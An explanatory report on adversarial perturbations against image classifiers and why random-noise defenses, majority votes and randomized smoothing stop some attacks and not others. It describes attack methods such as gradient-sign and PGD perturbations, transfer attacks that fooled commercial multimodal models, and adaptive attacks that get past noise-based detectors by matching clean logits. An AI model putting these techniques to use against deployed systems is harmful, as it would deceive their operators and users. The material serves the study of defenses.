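# Why random-noise defenses stop some adversarial perturbations and not others

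## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does a random-noise defense do?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that an attacker chooses so that the model gives a wrong answer. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text. Most of the research uses photographs, because a photograph is a long list of numbers and an attacker can alter all of them slightly without a person noticing. A random-noise defense alters the numbers again at random before the model processes them, which sometimes restores the right answer and sometimes leaves the attack as effective as before.

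A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers, three per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and the classifier in effect labels every point in that space. The points labelled "panda" make up one region, the points labelled "gibbon" make up another, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet. An attack changes an image's pixel values so that its point crosses this boundary.

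Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, correctly labelled as a panda, and raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon, though to a person it still looked like the same panda.

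Random changes of that size do very little. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared crafted and random changes on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Noise defenses are built on the hope that, if the pocket is small, random noise will move the input out of it.

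### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and the field uses four. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a change $v$ with entries $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Setting $p=2$ gives the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the largest absolute change, which is the L-infinity norm. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed.

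An input might have four values, all equal to 0.5. A dense perturbation changes almost every value a little, while a sparse perturbation changes a few values, possibly by a lot.

| Norm | Dense change (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | Sparse change (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (how many values changed) | 4 | 1 |
| L1 (sum of the changes) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L2 (straight-line length) | √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 | 0.2 |
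| L-infinity (largest single change) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The two changes have the same L2 length but differ in L-infinity and L0 size. A cap of 0.1 on L-infinity allows only the dense change, while a cap of 1 on L0 allows only the sparse one. The gap is much wider on real images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a change with an L2 length of 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8.

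Papers also count L0 in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so an L0 of ten can mean up to thirty changed values. They decline to name a best norm because none matches human perception perfectly.

A threat model is the set of stated limits on what the attacker may change, know and try, and a claim that a defense works means little without one. A norm and a limit on it, often called the budget, form one part of the threat model.

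### How an attacker finds the change

Suppose the classifier for the four-value input computes $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ and outputs "panda" when the result is below 0.3. The original input scores 0. The dense change raises the score to 0.4 and flips the output, while the sparse change raises it only to 0.2 and leaves the output the same. The dense change works because each of its four small changes has the same sign as the matching weight, so all four raise the score.

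Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel. In the toy example, randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each value flips the answer in one case out of sixteen. With 268,203 inputs and weights of similar size, the crafted perturbation changes the score about 500 times as much as a typical random one.

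Neural networks are not linear, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as a local substitute for the weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each input value rose. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, adding $\epsilon$ to each input value whose gradient is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ from each whose gradient is negative.

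Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the threat model allows. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection: whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity budget that just means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. For several images Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from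 this that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better.

The two standard scores for a defense are clean accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly without any attack, and robust accuracy, the share it answers correctly under a stated attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports both for 186 defended models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, while the best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. These defenses rely on adversarial training, or training the model on adversarial examples, and are the natural baseline for judging random-noise defenses.

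Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for defended classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. One classifier scores 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the strongest attack within the same budget.

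### One noisy copy, a vote, and a vote with a proof

Noise defenses come in three forms, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

The simplest random-noise defense randomly alters the input once and gives the result to the unchanged model. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used random resizing and padding instead of added noise. It enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331 pixels, with the image in a random position, which allows 12,528 different outcomes. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the paper's networks classified correctly. Perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's attack against an undefended network, Inception-v3, cut that network's accuracy to 0%. With the randomization added, accuracy on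 the same perturbed images was 96.9%. Against the one-step gradient sign attack at its largest setting, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition for defenses.

A majority-vote defense makes many noisy copies of an input, has the model label each one, and returns the most frequent label. Cao and Gong (2017) arrived at this defense in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* after measuring how a network labels the points around adversarial examples. They made nine adversarial versions of an image of the digit 0, one for each wrong digit, and drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each version. The network labelled most of those points 0, so the adversarial examples were only just past the decision boundary.

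Cao and Gong's defense draws points from such a cube around every input and takes a vote of their predicted labels. They make the cube as large as they can without losing accuracy on ordinary images. The defense cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attacks from 100% to under 20% on digits and under 7% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker doubled the size of the perturbation to push the input further past the boundary, the success rate on digits rose back to as much as 64%. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a later voting defense, Random Self-Ensemble (2018), which adds Gaussian noise both to the input and inside the network, and reports that it considerably reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

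The remaining form is a vote that comes with a proof. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) introduced it with a system named PixelDP, which adds noise at one layer of the network and runs the network several times on each input. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how far the distribution of a random output can shift when the input changes slightly. If one label's lead is too large for a shift within that limit to erase, no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

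Cohen and colleagues simplified the recipe and tightened the mathematics. They add Gaussian noise directly to the input $x$. The original model $f$ is the base classifier, and the smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever label $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. The whole procedure is called randomized smoothing, and its theorem uses the vote shares to compute a certified radius, an L2 distance within which the answer cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier answers correctly with a proof covering a stated radius. It is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy under any attack within that radius.

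A plain vote and a vote with a proof may look identical from outside. They differ in whether someone has worked out what the vote shares imply for the particular noise in use. Cohen and colleagues list Cao and Gong's method as a similar technique without a guarantee.

### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker sends a fixed adversarial example, computed against the undefended model or a different model. Xie and colleagues measured their 96.9% against this attacker, who is still a realistic threat. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built perturbations on three openly available image encoders and sent them to ten commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 77.1% of the attacks succeeded at an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

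A query attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it inputs and see the outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate that this takes 240,000 queries per gradient for a 200 by 200 colour image. Other methods need fewer queries, and some need only the final label. The label-only methods start from an image that the model already mislabels and move along the decision boundary towards the original image.

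A full-knowledge attacker knows the model's parameters and the defense's code, including the kind and level of the noise, but not the random numbers drawn at test time. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Such an attack can target the defense's average behaviour by averaging gradients over a sample of random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues considered attackers who knew about the randomization, but judged it computationally impossible to defeat all 12,528 outcomes at once, which this method does not require.

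Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that attackers of deployed systems would know this much, because a company can keep its parameters secret, and an intruder who could read them and alter the input data might as well change the prediction directly. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption that they would realistic, because an attacker can train a substitute model by querying the target and then transfer attacks from the substitute to the target. The doubt is fair when assessing the risk to a particular closed product. It has much less force when testing whether noise has removed the adversarial examples or only made them harder to find, because an attacker who lacks information may fail in either case.

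In Cao and Gong's results, the vote undid most of the original perturbations, but many of the doubled ones got through. The rest of this report is about what determines the outcome for a given perturbation, noise and attacker.

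## Why does noise undo some adversarial examples and leave others standing?

Random noise rarely changes how a network classifies an ordinary photograph, even when the noise is hundreds of times larger than an adversarial perturbation that would. A defender can therefore add a lot of noise with little loss of accuracy on clean images. But the same geometry that makes this possible also makes noise a weak defense against adversarial examples.

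### Why noise is mild and crafted changes are not

When an image lies near a flat decision boundary, an adversarial perturbation follows the shortest line to the boundary, so its whole length moves the image toward it. A random perturbation points in an arbitrary direction, and in a space of $d$ dimensions only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length typically lies along that line. It therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer to reach the boundary, which explains the factor of about 500 in the previous section.

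Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this and extended it to attackers who can use only some directions. They picked $s$ directions at random and considered every change that an attacker can build by combining them, which is a random subspace of $s$ dimensions. If $r^*$ is the shortest change that alters the label and $r_S^*$ is the shortest one inside the subspace, then with high probability

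$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{s}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

The attacker is unrestricted when $s = d$ and adds pure random noise when $s = 1$. The approximation is tight once $s$ reaches a few hundred but loose for a single random direction, which may run almost parallel to the boundary. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times longer than the shortest one, and that change may still be invisible on a large photograph.

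The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it, so a small ball means a sharp bend. Their formula requires the ball's radius to be at least $5d/s$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. For one random direction ($s = 1$) on a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3{,}072$), that is more than 15,000 times the distance, so even a very gentle bend can change how noise behaves in high dimensions.

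They tested the formula on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, in subspaces with as few as $d/100$ dimensions. The tests did not cover the case of a single random direction, where the curvature condition is hardest to meet. Separately, they built a perturbation from only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at different positions and sizes. The perturbed image looked the same as the original photograph, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

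### What errors under noise reveal

The same geometry allows a calculation in the other direction, from a model's errors under noise to the distance of its nearest adversarial example. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a flat boundary at distance $D$ from an image. A noisy copy crosses it when the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary exceeds $D$. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the image has. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$, the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, and so

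$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a model mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, then an error lies at distance $D = 0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$ from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 24 times farther away, at $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie only 0.17 from the original, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising.

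Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on five image classifiers, two for ImageNet and three for CIFAR-10. Some were trained ordinarily, some on noisy images, and one on adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and they used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than the noise results implied.

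The formula's prediction can still be far off for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ as "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When the search could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction. Noise rarely hits a small region belonging to another class, so the formula can miss a nearby error and gives only a rough scale for the distance to the nearest one.

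The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 theorem, limits how far errors can be from noisy images, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and the five networks came close to it. The limit applies to the noisy copies rather than the clean image, but it means that a defense cannot move errors far from noisy images without also making fewer mistakes on them.

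Ford and colleagues used this to test defenses without running an attack. A defense that really moves the boundary away should usually improve accuracy under Gaussian noise. They tried several published ImageNet defenses, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these defenses worked only by making gradients useless, an effect called gradient obfuscation. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

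A poor score on this test is a strong reason to suspect a defense, but it does not prove the defense is fake. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations without improving under noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, restricted PGD to a cone around a random direction and widened the cone until the attack succeeded. The wider the cone has to be on average, the rarer the successful perturbations are. Most of the defenses that strong attacks had defeated left this average width unchanged, so they had not removed even part of the adversarial examples.

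### How deep an example lies past the boundary

An adversarial example has already crossed the boundary, and the defender wants noise to carry it back. Suppose it lies a distance $m$ past a flat boundary. One noisy copy returns to the right side only if the part of the noise pointing back exceeds $m$, so

$$P(\text{one noisy copy is still wrong}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the four-value classifier of the previous section, the dense change raised the score 0.1 past the threshold. The weight vector has length 2, so the example lies 0.1/2 = 0.05 past the boundary. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a noisy copy stays wrong with probability $\Phi(0.05/0.25) = \Phi(0.2) \approx 0.58$. If the example were 0.5 past the boundary, the probability would be $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$.

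The classifier thus labels a single noisy copy correctly 42% of the time for the shallow example and 2% of the time for the deep one. A majority vote over many copies gets both examples wrong, because the classifier mislabels more than half of the copies. More noise does not change the outcome of the vote, because it lowers the share of wrong copies towards one half but never below it. For the same reason, smoothing leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged.

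If decision boundaries were flat, a single noisy copy could restore at most half of all adversarial examples, and a vote over many noisy copies could restore none. Experiments have repeatedly restored far more than these limits allow. A vote succeeds only when fewer of the noisy copies land in the wrong class than in the right one, which requires the boundary to curve around the adversarial example.

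### Why a vote needs a curved boundary

Suppose the wrong class occupies a large ball of radius $R$, the right class occupies everything outside it, and the adversarial example lies a distance $m$ inside the surface. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has an almost constant length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding it moves the example outwards by about $\sigma^2 d/(2R)$. If this exceeds $m$, most noisy copies leave the ball and the vote returns the right label.

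For a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.25$ the noise has a length of 13.9. With $R = 192$ the outward movement is 0.5, which gives these shares of noisy copies that stay wrong:

| Depth past the boundary | Flat boundary | Ball of radius 192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | more than 0.99 | 0.98 |

The vote easily corrects the shallowest example, ties on the middle one and fails on the deepest. Depth matters a great deal when the boundary is curved, which is consistent with Cao and Gong's result when they doubled the size of their perturbations.

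A ball of this size hardly looks curved, because its surface departs from a straight line by only 0.5 over a distance of 13.9, the length of the noise. Two-dimensional slices can therefore look flat, like those Ford and colleagues drew, even when the vote works. Real boundaries bend by different amounts in different directions, so the sum of all the curvatures replaces $d/R$. Thousands of slight curvatures with the same sign can matter more than one large curvature.

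Measurements suggest that the decision boundaries of ordinarily trained networks do bend in the direction that helps noise defenses. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined CIFAR-10 networks around correctly classified test images. They searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary lay close to each image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated points. They also measured curvature where the boundary separates an image from its adversarial version. In ordinarily trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the clean image, so the wrong class forms a bulge surrounded by the right class.

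*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported that decision boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. It used this bias to detect very small adversarial perturbations and to estimate the correct label.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary. If the arithmetic above holds, noise should rescue a smaller share of the examples that fool adversarially trained networks, at equal depth and noise level. Training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did, so a result about noise from one ordinarily trained network is weak evidence about a network trained differently.

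In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) averaged a CIFAR-10 network's predictions over planes that contained the adversarial direction and a random perpendicular one. Moving from the adversarial example in the random direction raised the probability of the right class, as though the example sat inside a narrow cone. The adversarial examples were also slightly farther from the decision boundary than clean images, at an average L2 distance of 0.37 against 0.27. If the boundary were flat, they would be more stable under noise than clean images, so their instability must come from the shape of the surrounding region.

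### How the shape of a change sets its reach

Depth depends on how far the attacker can move the input towards the boundary within the budget, which depends on whether the budget favours dense or sparse changes. In a linear model with a list of weights $w$, one for each input value, a change $v$ moves the input towards the boundary by $w \cdot v / \|w\|_2$.

Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the best change moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Its reach is

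$$\epsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

Under an L0 budget, the attacker may change $k$ values, each by up to 1 when values run from 0 to 1. The attacker does best by changing the $k$ values with the largest absolute weights, so the reach is the sum of those absolute weights divided by $\|w\|_2$. Under an L2 budget, the reach equals the budget regardless of the weights.

The spread of the weights decides which kind of change is more dangerous. For a CIFAR-10 image:

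| Weights | Dense change of 8/255 | One value changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 3,072 values | 1.74 | 0.018 |
| Equal on 32 values, zero elsewhere | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| All on one value | 0.031 | 1.0 |

When the weights are equal, a sparse attacker would need to change 97 values across their full range to match the dense change. When one value carries all the weight, the dense change has almost no effect. If the image's values are in the middle of the range, each sparse change can have only half as much effect, because a value of 0.5 can move by only 0.5.

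On a linear model with equal weights, noise swamps a change of 1 to a single value but not a change of 8/255 to each of 3,072 values. The 3,072 small changes all push the same way and move the input 1.74 towards the boundary. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically moves it only 0.25, because the noise on different values mostly cancels, while the single large change moves it 0.018. Looking at each value separately would suggest the opposite result, because the noise is eight times larger than a change of 8/255, while a change of 1 is four times larger than the noise.

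Suppose a clean image lies 0.23 from the boundary, as in Ford and colleagues' example. If all values have equal weight, the dense change moves the image 1.51 past the boundary, and adding noise almost never brings it back. The sparse change does not move it across. If one value carries all the weight, the sparse change moves the image 0.77 past the boundary, while the dense change does not move it across.

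The shape of a perturbation therefore matters here only through how far past the boundary it moves the input. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, so a dense and a sparse change that end at the same distance past a flat boundary survive it equally often. In a neural network, the gradient can stand in for a linear model's weights only near the current input, so the linear estimate is more reliable for a change of 8/255 per value than for a single value that moves across its whole range.

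### What noise did to fixed adversarial examples

Most of the evidence comes from fixed adversarial examples. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly after a transformation. They printed adversarial images made against the Inception v3 network, photographed the prints with a phone, and ran the photos through the network. Each measurement used 102 randomly chosen images, and the budgets below are L-infinity limits in brightness steps out of 255.

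| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Iterative, away from the right label | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Larger perturbations generally survived better, as the depth argument predicts. At the same budget, one-step examples survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a transformation destroys more easily. The ranking was the same when they applied single transformations to 1,000 images at budget 16. No transformation destroyed every adversarial example, but Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step ones.

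One-step examples are only relatively durable. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites an experiment in which random perpendicular changes rarely altered the labels of clean images but undid most one-step adversarial examples. This agrees with the 61.1% that Kurakin and colleagues measured at the smallest budget.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version in which they kept only images that the network mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. The one-step examples survived better under this filter, as one would expect, but the iterative ones survived worse. At budget 16, the destruction rate for the iterative attack away from the right label rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. In a linear model, confidence is proportional to depth, but these results show that this need not hold in a network.

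Recovery was higher in more recent tests that isolated the noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tuned PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to find the smallest successful perturbations, which cut accuracy to 0%. They then altered the inputs with methods including Gaussian and uniform noise, reduced colour depth and two kinds of compression. Each method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. Both results are well above the 50% recovery that a flat boundary would allow.

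Dziedzic and Krishnan compared different alterations at equal L2 size and found that they performed almost alike. A compression method with no randomness did as well as Gaussian noise, so the size of the disturbance mattered more than its kind. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) supports this with evidence from attacks. Its method made adversarial examples stable under Gaussian noise, and they also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, although the method had prepared them only for noise.

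Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a "recovery window", a range of noise levels strong enough to dominate the perturbation but weak enough for the network to still recognise the image. An attacker can close this window by using a somewhat larger perturbation that the network misclassifies with higher confidence, without knowing which alteration the defender uses. In the ball example, the noise must satisfy $\sigma^2 d/(2R) > m$. Greater depth raises the minimum noise level, until the noise needed would ruin clean images too.

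The high-confidence version of Carlini and Wagner's attack is the usual way to make deeper examples. A setting called $\kappa$ fixes how far the wrong label's score must lead all others before the attack stops increasing it. At $\kappa = 0$, the attack produces examples just past the boundary. Cao and Gong used this setting by default, and they made deeper examples by enlarging the finished perturbation instead of raising $\kappa$.

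Raising $\kappa$ under a tight L-infinity limit has a weaker effect. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's loss at $\kappa = 50$ and a limit of 8/255. More than 99% of the examples fooled the network, but over a range of noise levels the right class became the most probable one again. Despite their high scores for the wrong label, these examples were not in a region wide enough to survive noise. How far a perturbation moves the input seems to be a better guide to whether it survives noise than the network's confidence is, though none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed.

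### Noise as a detector

Roth and colleagues doubted that noise alone was a practical defense. In their tests on PGD examples, noise raised the average probability of the right class, but never enough to make it the most probable. Their attack used a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255. Dziedzic and Krishnan did recover correct predictions with noise, but their attack searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, and such shallow examples are the easiest to undo.

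Noise can also be used to detect adversarial examples. A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. One test adds random noise to an input many times and measures how much each other class's logit gains on the predicted class's, on average. Clean images show little systematic change, while adversarial examples tend to shift towards the correct class. The test flags an input when the shift exceeds a threshold.

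On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught between 99.6% and 99.9%. A second stage used the direction of the drift to guess the original label, which raised accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%. When Roth and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the attack over 100 noisy copies, the test still caught 71.4% of the examples.

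Two groups later broke the noise-based detection test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) splits the test's statistic into two parts, one that is large when noise often flips the prediction and one that is large when the network is unusually confident. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation leave examples near the decision boundary, where noise flips the prediction. PGD pushes the wrong class's score as high as it can, which makes the network overconfident. Averaging over noise during the attack prevents the flipping but not the overconfidence, so the test can still detect the example.

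The successful attack avoided both symptoms by searching, within the same limit of 8/255, for a perturbation that made the network's logits match those of a clean image from another class. The test caught 17% of these examples with one noise source and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged its objective over noise, the test caught none.

Hosseini and colleagues independently built a similar attack, which copies the typical logits of clean images with and without noise. The test had caught over 96% of their ordinary adversarial examples when the noise was strong enough, but it caught at most 2.2% of the new ones, even with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. The new examples were almost as stable under noise as clean images were. Instability under noise is therefore typical of the common attacks but not of adversarial examples in general, and an attacker who plans for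 the noise can avoid it.

### Sparse and dense examples under the same noise

Few studies directly compare sparse and dense adversarial examples under the same noise. Cao and Gong did so when they tested their vote over uniform noise against three targeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimise the L0, L2 and L-infinity size of the change respectively. All three had the low success rates given in the previous section, so a vote can undo small sparse perturbations as well as small dense ones.

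The comparison does not show what happens to examples farther past the boundary. All three versions stop just past it, and the L0 version uses the L2 attack to find its changes, which keeps them small. An attacker with an L0 budget could change the same few values by larger amounts without using more of that budget, but the default setting does not test this.

Roth and colleagues made dense perturbations sparse by keeping each entry with a fixed probability and setting the rest to zero. Their detector and its label correction together held accuracy roughly steady as the share of kept entries rose. This is only indirect evidence about sparse attacks, because a dense perturbation thinned this way is much weaker than one an attacker optimises to be sparse.

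*USAD* (2026) evaluates a statistical detector on optimised sparse attacks that change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. Two of the detector's three variants caught essentially all of the adversarial examples. These results measure only detection, so they do not show whether a vote over noisy copies would restore the correct label.

Theoretical work has also focused on the shape of the noise rather than the shape of the attack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis of random noise to several noise families, including sparse noise that resembles scattered black and white pixels. An experiment to isolate the effect of the attack's shape would take sparse and dense adversarial examples that lie equally far past the decision boundary of one network and add the same noise to both. If the boundary were flat, both kinds would survive equally often, so any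 difference on a real network would have to come from how the boundary curves around each kind.

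## What does a vote over Gaussian noise prove?

A stronger attack can lower the recovery rates in the previous section. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the certified radius can change the vote's answer, whatever attack produced it.

Cohen and colleagues proved the standard version. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the input $x$ its most common label, A, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up label, B. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input closer to $x$ than

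$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It equals 0 at 0.5, 2.00 at 0.977 and 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. With two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and 1% "gibbon", the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, the noise has a typical length of 97, about 170 times the radius.

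The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be any function from inputs to labels. Most other certification methods analyze a network layer by layer, and in 2019 none of them worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Suppose an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The defender knows that 99% of the noisy copies of $x$ are labelled "panda", but not which points of the input space have that label. The noisy copies of $x + \delta$ follow the same distribution as those of $x$, shifted by $\delta$. The proof gives the smallest share of the shifted distribution that could be labelled "panda".

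Begin with a single point $z$ and compare how likely it is in the two clouds. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The only part that changes with $z$ is $\delta \cdot (z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attacker's move. Points far enough ahead of $x$ become more likely after the shift, and the rest become less likely.

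An opponent who could choose any base classifier that labels 99% of the original cloud "panda" would want it to label as little of the shifted cloud "panda" as possible. The best strategy is to give the label first to the points with the lowest ratio, which are the ones farthest behind $x$, and then work forwards until 99% of the original cloud has it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistical testing, proves that no other strategy does better.

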